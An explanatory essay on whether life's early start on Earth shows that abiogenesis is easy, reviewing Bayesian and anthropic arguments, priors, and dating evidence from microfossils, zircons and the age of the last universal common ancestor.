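# Does life's early start on Earth show that life begins easily?

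## The argument and the dates it rests on

Abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is known to have happened only on Earth, where it seems to have happened early. Earth formed a little over 4.5 billion years ago, and the oldest claimed traces of life are between 3.5 and 4.2 billion years old. For part of the time in between, the planet was too hot and impacts from space were too violent for anything to live. Life may therefore have begun within a few hundred million years of conditions becoming tolerable, and many scientists have concluded that it begins easily wherever conditions are right. Others reply that one case leaves the question open, or that observers would tend to find an early start in their planet's past even if life almost never begins. Geologists abbreviate a billion years as Gyr, a million years as Myr and "billion years ago" as Gya.

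The simple form of the argument is that probable events tend to happen soon, and life happened soon, so life is probable. In *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is …*, Lineweaver and Davis (2002) compare abiogenesis to a daily lottery with unknown odds. A gambler who wins within three days has some reason to think the odds were good, because such a quick win would be very unlikely if the chance were one in a million.

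Observers should expect to find themselves on a planet where life began. This would be true even if life had begun on only one planet in the universe, so they learn little from the fact that it began on theirs. They may learn more from the date, because life could have begun early or late in the planet's history. Lineweaver and Davis therefore compare Earth to a gambler who is picked at random from a group who all won within twelve days, and who turns out to have won within the first three.

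### The model that all sides share

Most formal work on the question, whichever answer it favours, starts from the same model. Life starts on a lifeless planet with early-Earth conditions at a constant rate λ, the abiogenesis rate. When λ is small, it is simply the chance of a start per Gyr. The chance that a planet is still lifeless after a time t is e^(−λt), so the chance that life has started by then is

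1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ. Take t = 0.2 Gyr, one of the shorter gaps that researchers propose for Earth. If λ = 10 per Gyr, the average wait is 100 Myr, and life has started within 0.2 Gyr on 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, of planets. If λ = 0.01 per Gyr, the average wait is 100 Gyr, about seven times the present age of the universe, and the figure is 1 − e^(−0.002), or 0.2%.

Everyone accepts that chemistry took more than one step to become biology. The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, defends the model as a summary in which λ combines all the steps and pathways that lead to life. The model counts only the first time life begins, so the great changes that life later made to the planet do not matter.

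The assumption that the young Earth stayed equally suitable throughout is harder to defend. In *The Emergence of an Urable Earth*, Guo, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that life could begin in some periods but not in others, depending on the combination of temperature, ocean acidity, nutrients and dry land. If the favourable periods all fell within the first few hundred million years, life had to start early or not at all, and an early start would not be evidence of a high λ. Lineweaver and Davis concede that the same problem arises if life needed heat from impacts, because it could then have begun only during the bombardment.

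Researchers use Bayes' theorem to get from the percentages to a conclusion about λ. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, easy life (λ = 10) and rare life (λ = 0.01), and the evidence is that life started within 0.2 Gyr. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before considering the evidence, say 50%. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, which is 0.86 for easy life and 0.002 for rare life. The ratio of the two likelihoods, about 430, is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this factor gives odds of 430 to 1, so the posterior, the probability of easy life after considering the evidence, is 99.8%. A prior of one in a thousand for easy life would give a posterior of about 30%, which is why the choice of prior has drawn so much criticism.

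### What observers can learn from their own planet

The factor of 430 does not account for the difficulty about winners, which the physicist Brandon Carter put in Bayesian form in 1983. As Whitmire (2025) restates it in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, observers find life on their planet whether abiogenesis is easy or hard, so the likelihood is 1 on both hypotheses and the posterior equals the prior.

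Whitmire rejects the conclusion. Three heads in a row do not have a probability of 1 merely because they have already happened. The right likelihood is the one that held before the tosses. Applying this rule to Earth before life began, Whitmire puts the chance of life near 1 if abiogenesis is easy and below 1/10 if it is hard. Life's existence alone then gives a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of easy abiogenesis.

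The coin analogy fits poorly, though, because the person tossing the coin would also have been there to see tails. Whitmire offers a closer analogy, in which a person wonders whether their parents used contraception and rightly takes their own existence as evidence that they did not. But that person knows that some couples use contraception and others don't, and that most children come from couples who don't. The question about abiogenesis is whether life begins easily on all Earth-like planets or with difficulty on all of them.

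Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate the probability that at least one observer exists anywhere. If there are N suitable planets and observers arise on each with probability p, the result is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a million planets this is close to 1 whenever p is well above one in a million, so the existence of observers counts against only the very lowest values of p. Under one rival rule, which the statistician Radford Neal proposed, a person's existence is strong evidence for abundant life, and Brewer and colleagues regard this conclusion as a reason to reject the rule. Many authors agree with Carter here and use the date of life's start as their evidence.

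The problem partly affects the date too. The 0.2% in the example is a share of all planets, including those where life never began and nobody exists to date its origin. This creates an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can look back only on histories that produced observers. Suppose the habitable window T, the span during which a planet can support both the origin of life and its evolution into observers, is 5.3 Gyr. With λ = 0.01, life begins within this window on only 5.2% of planets, but on 3.9% of those planets it begins within the first 0.2 Gyr. The corresponding figure for easy life is 86%, so the Bayes factor is about 22.

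Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, considers what follows if evolution from first life to observers always takes about 3.7 Gyr. Observers could then arise on Earth only if life began by 2.8 Gya, within the first 1.6 Gyr of the window. Among slow planets that meet this condition, about 13% have life within 0.2 Gyr, and the Bayes factor falls to about 7. It falls further if evolution must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps".

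### When the window opened

The usual starting point is 4.404 ± 0.008 Gya, a date that Wilde and colleagues published in 2001. It comes from zircons, small crystals that can outlast the rock in which they formed. Many of the ancient zircons from the Jack Hills in Western Australia contain more of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 than mantle crystals do, probably because their source rock reacted with liquid water near the surface before it sank and melted. Guo and colleagues accept that liquid water existed by about 4.4 Gya, but they caution that zircons cannot show how far the oceans extended or whether they lasted without interruption.

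Early oceans would have been of little use to life if impacts kept boiling them away. In 2002 Lineweaver and Davis could only place the last sterilising impact between 4.44 and 3.7 Gya. Abramov, Medvegy and colleagues (2026), in *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, have since simulated how the bombardment heated the crust. In their model, about 40 impacts large enough to vaporise the oceans strike between 4.5 and 4.29 Gya. The rate falls from six or seven per 10 Myr at the start to at most one per 10 Myr after 4.43 Gya. Abramov and colleagues judge conditions best for early RNA-based life at about 4.33 Gya, or nearer 4.4 Gya if less material fell. Guo and colleagues point out that even the large impacts may have spared microbes deep underground.

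The Moon's age is also uncertain. The collision that formed it would have sterilised the planet, and most researchers date it to about 4.51 Gya, but Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, favours a recent re-dating to 4.36 Gya. That date is hard to reconcile with signs of water at 4.4 Gya. If Earth became habitable later, life's start looks faster. If life existed by 4.2 Gya, it took at most 0.13 Gyr to appear counting from 4.33 Gya, compared with 0.20 Gyr from the usual starting point.

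### The oldest traces of life

The firmest early evidence of life is also the youngest. Kipping uses microfossils from 3.465-Gyr-old rocks in Western Australia and describes them as undisputed. "Undisputed" is a little strong for any single fossil of this age, but the date does not depend on one find. According to Westall, signs of life are abundant and the rocks well preserved from about 3.5 Gya onwards, and microbes had already diversified into several ways of living. This variety suggests that life had been evolving for some time.

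Older rocks are scarcer and in worse condition. In 2016 Nutman and colleagues reported stromatolites, layered structures built by microbial mats, in rocks 3.7 Gyr old from Isua in southwest Greenland. The structures are one to four centimetres high and resemble accepted stromatolites from Australia. But heat and pressure have strongly deformed the Isua rocks, as later studies of cut faces highlighted, so the shapes are hard to interpret. Isua also has carbon and iron with isotope ratios that microbes could have produced, though Westall finds a possible non-biological source for each of these signs. She still thinks life very likely existed by then, largely because it was so widespread and varied soon afterwards.

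The claim that life existed by 4.1 Gya rests on flecks of graphite inside one zircon from the Jack Hills, which Bell and colleagues described in 2015. Organisms take up the light isotope carbon-12 more readily than carbon-13, and the graphite has about as little carbon-13 as biology would produce. Bell and colleagues considered and discounted other explanations. Westall is less sure, because processes in the crust or carbon from meteorites could produce the same ratio. Filaments from Nuvvuagittuq in Quebec might be as old as 4.3 Gyr, but the rocks are more probably 3.7 Gyr old, and the filaments may not be fossils.

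### Dating the last universal common ancestor

The earliest date in wide use comes from genes and is the estimated age of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the population from which all known life descends. LUCA was not the first life, so its age gives only a latest possible date for abiogenesis. Proteins in separate lineages accumulate differences, and biologists use fossils of known age to convert those differences into years. This method, called a molecular clock, is least reliable at the root of the tree, where LUCA normally sits, because errors build up towards the root and there is nothing beyond it to check the rate of change against.

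Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, avoided this problem by using five sets of genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived. LUCA passed both copies to its descendants. In a tree of all the copies, the root is the duplication, and LUCA appears twice further up, once on each side. Both appearances must have the same age, and a fossil date can be used on both sides of the tree, which reduces the uncertainty. With 13 such calibrations, the team dated LUCA to about 4.2 Gya (4.09 to 4.33). The paper also gives a broader range of 3.94 to 4.52 Gya.

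In their commentary *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, Goldman and Becerra (2024) welcome the study but stress how uncertain any such date must be. Mutation rates vary over time and between lineages, and natural selection acts strongly on the proteins suitable for such a deep tree, which makes mutations an even less reliable measure of time. They also find the result surprising, because Moody and colleagues reconstruct LUCA as an organism with about 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern microbe, and a date of 4.2 Gya leaves only 100 to 200 Myr for such an organism to evolve.

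Clock dates also depend on the oldest age that researchers allow. Moody and colleagues set this limit at the Moon-forming impact. Boden, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, used different clocks with a limit of 4.40 Gya and obtained dates of 4.38 to 4.39 Gya for LUCA. The limit may have strongly influenced these dates, since they fall just below it.

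*Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (2025) studies the enzymes that match amino acids to the genetic code. When the age of the tree's root was left unconstrained, standard methods placed it at least 3 Gyr before Earth existed. The paper's explanation is that early life used fewer amino acids and changed in rapid bursts, so a steady clock overestimates the deepest ages. The study took LUCA's date from Moody's team as an input, so its result does not refute 4.2 Gya. It does give a reason to suspect that errors in deep clock dates tend to make them too old, and a younger LUCA would mean a longer t.

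### When the window closes

Kipping ends the window with the death of land plants, since animals depend on plants for food and oxygen. The standard estimate is Caldeira and Kasting's, from 1992. As the Sun brightens, Earth warms and its silicate rocks weather faster, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air. In about 0.9 Gyr, carbon dioxide would fall below 10 parts per million, too little even for hardy plants such as maize. Adding 0.9 to 4.404 gives the T of 5.304 Gyr in Kipping's papers.

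Newer models predict a longer future for the biosphere. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, cite evidence that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In that case, carbon dioxide stops falling for a time, and plants survive until heat kills them 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr from now. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, obtain 1.35 to 1.87 Gyr with a three-dimensional climate model, depending on how weathering behaves and what plants can tolerate. Strong seafloor weathering could shorten the span, but Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, still find that more than 1 Gyr is likely. A T of around 6 Gyr is therefore at least as defensible as 5.3. The longer window makes an early start slightly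 better evidence that life begins easily, because it leaves more time for a late start.

The choice of evidence for first life matters much more. The four candidate dates give values of t, counted from 4.404 Gya, that differ by a factor of almost five. If the evidence is sound, each value is an upper limit on the true delay, because life must have begun before it left the trace.

| Evidence | Age (Gya) | t (Gyr) | Standing |
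|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.94 | Firmest; many other signs of life from about 3.5 Gya |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | Disputed; the rocks are badly deformed |
| Carbon in a zircon, Western Australia | 4.1 | 0.30 | Disputed; the carbon may not be biological |
| LUCA, from duplicated genes | 4.2 (4.09–4.33) | 0.20 (0.07–0.31) | Indirect; depends on clock model and age limits |

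## The case that a quick start shows life begins easily

All four dates in the table for the first trace of life fall within the first fifth of Earth's habitable window. Lineweaver and Davis made the first formal estimate of what this early start implies about the probability of abiogenesis, and Kipping later developed the argument furthest. Both calculations allow for the fact that observers can exist only where life began.

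### The lottery

In their 2002 paper, Lineweaver and Davis divide time into equal periods and write q for the chance that life starts in any one of them. If a period lasts d Gyr, then q = 1 − e^(−λd). They set the period to the longest time abiogenesis could have taken on Earth, so life on Earth started in the first period, like a player winning a daily lottery on the first day.

Lineweaver and Davis find this length by subtraction. Earth is 4.566 Gyr old. They estimate that heat and impacts kept it lifeless for 0.5 ± 0.4 Gyr and that life has existed for about 4.0 Gyr. That leaves about 0.1 Gyr, with a rough upper limit of 0.6 Gyr (600 Myr), which they cautiously use for their main result. They also cite a much lower maximum of 25 Myr for an origin at the exposed surface, from a 1989 study by Oberbeck and Fogleman.

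If q is 0.3, 93% of Earth-like planets have life after 4.566 Gyr, and on 32% of those it began within the first 600 Myr. If q is 0.03, about 20% have life, and on 14% of those it began that early. An inhabited planet picked at random is therefore a little over twice as likely to have had an early start if q is 0.3 than if it is 0.03.

In general, if a group of gamblers all won within N days, the chance that one picked at random won on the first day is

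q / (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The numerator is the share of all players who win on the first day, and the denominator is the share who win by day N. For planets, N is the longest time abiogenesis could have taken divided by the upper limit on the time it actually took. If N = 1, the expression equals 1 for every q, because everyone in the group won on the first day by definition, and we learn nothing about the odds from an early win.

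The main result uses N = 2, meaning that life began within 600 Myr but could have taken up to 1.2 Gyr. Lineweaver and Davis keep N low because observers also need time to evolve, so life may have had to begin within Earth's first one or two billion years. With N = 2 the expression simplifies to 1/(2 − q), which rises from 0.5 when q is close to 0 to 1 when q is 1. The early start therefore never favours one value of q over another by more than a factor of two.

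To turn this into a range for q, Lineweaver and Davis use a prior that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior probability that q is below some value x is then ln(2/(2 − x)) / ln 2. This equals 5% when x is 0.068, so q exceeds 0.07 at 95% confidence. The chance that life starts within two periods is 1 − (1 − q)², or 13% at that value of q. They conclude that life has begun on more than 13% of planets that resemble Earth and are older than about 1 Gyr, though critics attribute most of this result to the prior.

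The first version of the paper, from 2002, gave the limit as 33%. Lineweaver and Davis lowered it after Don Page pointed out an error in how they had plotted the curve. The calculation above confirms the lower figure.

The limit depends heavily on N. In a follow-up, *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, Lineweaver and Davis give limits of 13% for N = 2, 36% for N = 4 and 85% for N = 10, and they acknowledge that N is hard to estimate. More recent dates would support a value above 2. If life existed 0.2 Gyr into the window and could have started as late as 1.6 Gyr into it, N is about 8.

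### What the lottery assumes

The 13% applies only to planets that share Earth's q. Lineweaver and Davis think many planets do, because Earth does not seem special in its energy supply, temperature, water or basic chemistry. If q changes only slowly as these conditions change, a planet that differs a little from Earth will have nearly the same q.

The chemistry might instead be extremely sensitive to some peculiarity of the young Earth. Only near-copies of Earth would then share its q, and since those copies would also share its quick start, N would again be 1. Lineweaver and Davis therefore do not claim to have shown that life is common. Their result limits the share of suitable planets on which life begins. This share is one term in the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. They have only a qualitative answer to the separate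 question of how many planets are suitable in the detailed chemical sense.

They also assume that observers did not need a quick start. Observers work out the age of their planet whenever they evolve, so if life had begun 1 Gyr later, they would have found Earth to be 5.566 Gyr old. This argument works as long as the planet stays habitable. On the estimates in the previous section, Earth has between 0.9 and 1.9 Gyr left for plants and animals, so observers may still have had time to evolve after a delay of 1 Gyr, but not after one of 3 Gyr.

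The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in 2002. Lineweaver and Davis answered that it becomes less serious if abiogenesis took much less time than the one or two billion years that remain. Their upper limit of 600 million years is not much less than a billion, so their answer is stronger if abiogenesis took 200 million years, as the LUCA date implies.

### Adding the time that evolution needs

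Kipping's 2020 paper builds this problem into the model. Life starts at the rate λ, observers then evolve from it at a second constant rate, which is also unknown, and both events must happen within the window T. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner had earlier tried a few fixed values for the time that evolution needs, whereas Kipping estimates it together with λ. An observer here is any being that could do this kind of analysis, which in practice means human civilisation. Dating its start to the first humans or to the first radio signal makes no difference, because a few million years are negligible on this scale.

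Kipping then compares a fast case, in which the average wait for life is far shorter than t, with a slow case, in which it is far longer than T. The likelihood approaches a constant in each case, so people who disagree about which very low rates are most plausible will still calculate the same Bayes factor. Kipping leaves out intermediate rates, arguing that life probably arises either on almost all planets like the early Earth or on very few. A share near one half would require the rate of a chemical process to match the lifetime of a biosphere by coincidence.

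The case for easy life is weakest if observers also evolve slowly, because an early start may then be necessary for anyone to exist. The Bayes factor for this case follows from geometry. If we plot the wait for life on one axis and the time from life to observers on the other, the possible histories fill a right-angled triangle with two sides of length T and an area of T²/2, because the two durations must add up to less than T. If both processes are very slow, each is about as likely to happen at one time in the window as at any other, so all points in the triangle are equally probable.

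Now mark the histories that match Earth's record. Life began at some unknown moment before its first trace, so the wait for life lies between 0 and t. The uncertainty about that moment carries over to the time that evolution took, which therefore has a range of the same width. The matching histories form a square of area t², and their share of the triangle is

t² / (T²/2) = 2t²/T²

If life is fast, the wait for it is practically zero and the triangle collapses into a line of length T, along which only the second duration varies. The matching histories occupy a stretch of length t, so their share is t/T. Dividing this by the share for slow life gives the Bayes factor:

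(t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T/(2t)

Without the second process, the same reasoning would have given T/t, so allowing for slow evolution halves the result. Planets where life starts early leave more time for observers to evolve, so early starts are over-represented among planets with observers. Similarly, in the earlier example, leaving out lifeless planets gave a Bayes factor of about 22 for λ = 10 over λ = 0.01, and allowing for slow evolution reduces it to between 11 and 12.

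The square fits inside the triangle only if T is greater than 2t + s, where s is the time from the first trace of life to the first observers. In other words, Earth must have more habitable time left than life took to leave its first trace. Otherwise a corner of the square sticks out, and Kipping's 2025 paper gives the Bayes factor as

Tt / (4(T − s)t − 2t² − (T − s)²)

With 0.9 Gyr left, this version is needed only for the Australian microfossils, where it agrees with T/(2t) to within 1%. There is also a case for using T/(2t) throughout, because the two durations must add up to the 4.404 Gyr between the opening of the window and today. Strictly, then, the matching histories lie along a diagonal of the square, which stays within the triangle.

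### From 2.8 to 13

Kipping obtains a Bayes factor in favour of fast abiogenesis of 2.8 for the microfossils (t = 0.939 Gyr) and 8.7 for the carbon in the Jack Hills zircon (t = 0.304 Gyr). Both are minimum values across the possible rates of evolution. If observers usually evolve faster than the calculation assumes, a late start would also have left them enough time, so the early start is stronger evidence that life begins easily. Averaging over the possible rates raises the two factors only slightly, to about 3.1 and 9.6. However, the minimum values assume that evolution behaves like a single random step, and a series of hard steps would lower them.

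Kipping calculates that if the oldest evidence of life were only 0.68 Gyr old, the Bayes factor would be below 1 and would favour slow abiogenesis instead.

The evidence is much less informative about the value of λ. With the zircon date, the best-fitting rate corresponds to an average wait of 46 Myr. A rate ten times higher fits almost as well, because life could have begun long before it left a trace. Even a rate ten times lower has just over half the likelihood of the best-fitting rate.

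In *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare'*, a 2020 Live Science article, two astronomers who had no part in the work, Will Farr and Pauline Barmby, describe Kipping's model as well designed and rigorous. Farr added that applying it to aliens would take a lot of further work and many subjective choices. Kipping had already said that the calculation is about what would happen if Earth's own history ran again, and that it extends to other planets only if they have similar conditions and keep them for a billion years or more.

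Both Bayes factors from 2020 were below 10, the conventional threshold for strong evidence. The LUCA date of 4.2 Gya reduces t to 0.204 Gyr, which raises the Bayes factor to 13 in Kipping's 2025 paper. The last column of the table gives the posterior for someone who initially thought fast and slow abiogenesis equally likely.

| Evidence | t (Gyr) | Bayes factor for fast abiogenesis | Posterior from a 50% prior |
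|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Western Australia | 0.94 | 2.8 | 74% |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 0.70 | 3.8 | 79% |
| Carbon in a zircon, Western Australia | 0.30 | 8.7 | 90% |
| LUCA | 0.20 | 13 | 93% |

The figure of 13 changes little with the length of the window. If the biosphere has 1.8 Gyr left instead of 0.9, the figure rises to 15.2. Kipping finds the lowest value, 11.3, for a window of 4.6 Gyr, which would mean plants die out only 200 Myr from now.

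Kipping also considers that humans may not have been the first civilisation on Earth, since traces of a very old one might not have survived. An earlier civilisation would mean that evolution from first life to observers took less time. Even so, the lowest Bayes factor for any length of window is 10.4 if the first civilisation arose 350 Myr ago, and 10.0 if it arose 535 Myr ago, when animal life was only beginning to diversify. These two figures are needlessly pessimistic because they apply to windows that would already have closed. For any window that lasts at least until today, the Bayes factor stays above 10.7.

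The date of first life matters far more, because t is in the denominator. Kipping's 68% interval for the Bayes factor, which reflects the uncertainty in LUCA's age, runs from 9.9 to 18.4, so its lower end is just short of the threshold of 10. With a T of 5.304 Gyr, the factor reaches 10 only if life existed by about 4.14 Gya. It drops to 5.7 if LUCA lived at 3.94 Gya, the young end of the broader range that Moody and colleagues give. It rises to about 20 if the window opened later, at 4.33 Gya, the date that Abramov and colleagues favour.

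Kipping acknowledges that the claim of strong evidence depends on the LUCA date, which is a recent estimate and may not stand up to scrutiny. Planets with conditions like Earth's may also be extremely rare, in which case life could begin quickly on them and still be almost absent from the universe.

### How much the early date can support

Brewer and colleagues compare Kipping's approach with one that Brewer published in 2008. They simplify Kipping's model by leaving out the separate process for observers and by treating t as the actual date of abiogenesis. The likelihood of a given rate is then proportional to

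λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

Brewer's 2008 version has the same form but replaces T with the time from Earth's formation to today, about 4.5 Gyr. Brewer and colleagues show that this version is compatible with Kipping's. Kipping's version uses both the date of abiogenesis and the present date as evidence, while Brewer's takes the present date as given and uses only the date of abiogenesis as evidence.

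The choice makes little practical difference. With t = 0.5 Gyr, the value Brewer and colleagues use, the best-fitting rate is 2 per Gyr. If T is 5.3 Gyr, the likelihood of that rate is 3.9 times that of a rate close to zero. In Brewer's version the ratio is 3.3. Both versions favour the view that life begins easily, as Lineweaver and Davis, and also Kipping, maintain. But as the rate λ falls, the likelihood levels off instead of dropping to zero, so a rate of one-millionth per Gyr fits the early date about as well as one-thousandth per Gyr. Brewer and colleagues therefore conclude that the early date does not rule out even very low rates.

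## The case that the early date settles little

*The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008), an early critique of the lottery argument, relied on the same levelling-off. Brewer assumed that life began within the first 0.25 Gyr of a 4.3-Gyr history. If life almost never begins, humans would have to be lucky, "but not obscenely so" in Brewer's words, because life would still begin that early on about 6% of the planets that have it.

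### The most that the date can show

The astrophysicists Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put a ceiling on the evidence. They write Δt₁ for the time life took to appear, and Δt₂ for the time it could have taken and still left room for observers to evolve by today. Among planets where life began within Δt₂, the share where it began within Δt₁ is

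(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

This share is the likelihood of λ, and it levels off when λ is very high or very low. With Δt₁ = 0.2 Gyr and Δt₂ = 3 Gyr, the likelihood is 0.86 when λ is 10 per Gyr and practically 1 when λ is 100 or more. It is 0.068 when λ is 0.01 and 0.067 when λ is one-millionth, and it never falls below 1/15. At such low rates, if life begins within the 3 Gyr, it almost certainly begins only once and is about equally likely to do so at any moment, so the chance that it begins in the first 0.2 Gyr is about 0.2/3. The evidence can therefore favour fast over slow abiogenesis by at most a factor of Δt₂/Δt₁, which is 15 here.

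| Spiegel and Turner's case | Δt₁ (Gyr) | Δt₂ (Gyr) | Largest Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |

In the optimistic case, life existed by 3.8 billion years ago and observers need at least 1 billion years to evolve. In one version of the conservative case, the first evidence of life dates from 3.2 billion years ago and observers need at least 3.1 billion years, so life had to begin almost as early as it did for observers to exist by now. In the hypothetical case, life took only 10 million years to begin, but there is no direct evidence for this.

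The dates have improved since then, but the spread remains. If the window opened at 4.404 Gya and observers need 3.1 Gyr, the ceiling is 1.4 for the Australian microfossils and 6.4 for LUCA. If observers need only 1 Gyr, the ceilings are 3.6 and 17. Lineweaver and Davis themselves call the extra time that abiogenesis could have taken a "rather controversial unknown" in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, their reply to a critic.

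Spiegel and Turner make two simplifications, and correcting either would weaken the evidence further. They assume that observers are equally likely to evolve no matter when life begins before the deadline, whereas in Kipping's model observers are more likely to evolve on planets where life starts early. They also give every Earth-like planet the same λ. If λ varies, observers will tend to live on planets where it is unusually high, so their own planet will be a poor guide to the rest.

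### What a flat prior assumes

The formula above is the lottery formula in different notation. If q is 1 − e^(−λΔt₁) and N is Δt₂/Δt₁, the formula becomes q / (1 − (1 − q)^N), which Lineweaver and Davis used in 2002. Their critics accept the likelihood but object to the prior.

Treating all values of q as equally likely nearly rules out very rare life before any evidence is considered, even though it sounds neutral. It gives 90% of the probability to values above 0.1 and only one millionth to values below one in a million. Brewer shows that it is equivalent to a prior on the average wait that falls off as the inverse square of the wait.

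Under the flat prior alone, q exceeds 0.05 with 95% probability, so the chance that life starts within two periods is at least 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The early date raises the limit on q to 0.068 and the limit on this chance to 13%. Most of the published limit therefore comes from the flat prior. This objection is weaker for larger values of N, where the date is better evidence. With N = 10, the flat prior alone gives a limit of 40%, and the date raises it to 85%.

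Spiegel and Turner compare three priors. The first treats all values of λ up to 1,000 per Gyr as equally likely, and the second does the same for all average waits between 1 Myr and 1,000 Gyr. The third, a log-uniform prior, gives equal probability to each factor of ten in λ from 0.001 to 1,000 per Gyr. For each prior, the table shows the chance in their optimistic case that λ is below 1 per Gyr, meaning an average wait of more than 1 Gyr.

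| What the prior treats as equally likely | Chance that λ < 1 before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All values of λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| All average waits | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| All factors of ten in λ | 50% | 9% |

The first two priors lead to opposite conclusions, each already built into the prior. The evidence has much effect on the conclusion only under the log-uniform prior. Spiegel and Turner prefer this prior because it does not assume even the order of magnitude of λ. Brewer adds that it stays the same whatever unit of time we choose. Spiegel and Turner print about 12% for the last entry in the table, but integrating their formula gives 9%.

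### How far down the prior reaches

A log-uniform prior needs a lower limit, and the result depends on it. Spiegel and Turner try three limits. If each star has one Earth-like planet, a rate of 10⁻³ per Gyr corresponds roughly to life arising around one star in 200, 10⁻¹¹ to life arising once in our galaxy, and 10⁻²² to life arising once in the observable universe.

The calculation is easiest in factors of ten. The likelihood averages 0.82 across the three factors of ten from 1 to 1,000 per Gyr, for a total weight of 2.47. The three from 10⁻³ to 1 have a total weight of only 0.25, so the chance that λ is below 1 is 0.25 out of 2.72, or 9%. Each further factor of ten below 10⁻³ adds 1/15 to the total weight, because the likelihood has levelled off. Extending the prior down to 10⁻¹¹ adds eight factors of ten and raises the chance to 24%, and extending it to 10⁻²² adds nineteen and raises the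 chance to 38%.

Kipping's Bayes factor of 13 has the same limit, because a Bayes factor only multiplies a person's starting odds. A prior that reaches down to 10⁻²², with equal weight on each factor of ten, has 22 factors of ten below 1 per Gyr and three above. If we call rates below 1 per Gyr slow and rates above it fast, the odds on fast abiogenesis start at 3 to 22. Multiplying by 13 gives 39 to 22, which leaves a 36% chance that abiogenesis is slow.

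| Prior reaches down to (per Gyr) | Chance that λ < 1 before the evidence | After the optimistic case | After a Bayes factor of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% | 7% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% | 22% |
| 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% | 36% |

The early date still moves someone who begins 88% confident that λ is below 1 to thinking it is more likely above 1. If life had taken 10 Myr, that confidence would drop to about 6%. But even then, the chance that λ is below 1 would pass 50% if the prior reached down to about 10⁻³⁶, and with no lower limit the probabilities cannot add up to 1. Brewer concludes that without an independent reason to exclude extremely long waits, the date cannot put any meaningful bound on λ.

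### Should fast and slow start out level?

Kipping agrees that the results depend on the lower limit and abandons the log-uniform prior for that reason, since we have no basis for choosing the limit. Kipping instead works with f, the share of reruns of Earth's history in which life would begin within the window. On this view, a fair prior should make f as likely to be above one half as below it. It should also favour values near 0 and 1, in keeping with the decision to leave out intermediate rates. Kipping therefore uses a prior proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)). The odds on fast abiogenesis then start at 1 to 1, and the 93% for LUCA is calculated from those odds.

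This prior is less extreme than the flat prior, but it also nearly excludes the pessimists' hypothesis that life is very rare before any evidence is considered. It assigns a probability of only about 0.06% to values of f below one in a million.

A log-uniform prior can be fair in the same sense, but only if its upper limit rises as its lower limit falls. By Kipping's formula, a lower limit of 10⁻²² per Gyr requires an upper limit of about 1.7 × 10²⁰ per Gyr, which is an average wait of less than a thousandth of a second. No chemistry could build a cell that fast. Since the speed at which life can begin is limited, and we know of no limit to how slowly it can begin, there is some reason to start with more than half of the probability on the slow side, though it is hard to say how much more. Being able to write down many factors of ten below 1 per Gyr is not evidence that the true rate is among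 them.

### What chemistry offers

A good theory of how life began would replace these assumptions with a calculation, but current theories differ enormously on how likely life is to begin. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, cites work by Jeremy England, according to which physics favours the emergence of life and may make it nearly automatic, and a paper by Tomonori Totani, according to which life begins less than once per observable universe.

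*The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) estimates that a first simple cell contained about a billion bits of information. Assembling it in 500 Myr would require a net gain of only two bits a year, far less than the early Earth's chemistry could have supplied. The difficulty is keeping the gains, because if progress could reverse direction at random, it would have to persist in one direction for about 250 Myr at a time to finish in time. If it persisted for only a year at a time, assembly would take about 10¹⁷ years, millions of times the age of the universe.

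Endres calls these estimates crude and does not derive a value for λ. The figure of a billion bits comes mainly from the size of a computer model of a modern bacterium and is probably far too high for a first cell. The result also ranges from feasible to hopeless depending on one quantity that nobody has measured, so for now it supports a wide prior.

### Whether our existence counts as evidence

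The dispute over the lower limit would disappear if the denominator in Spiegel and Turner's formula were unjustified. They include it because observers can exist only where life began in time. Whitmire's rule, that likelihoods should be those that held before life began, would remove the denominator and leave a likelihood of 1 − e^(−λΔt₁), which falls towards zero as λ does. In the optimistic case, the chance that λ is below 1 would then be about 3%, however low the prior's lower limit.

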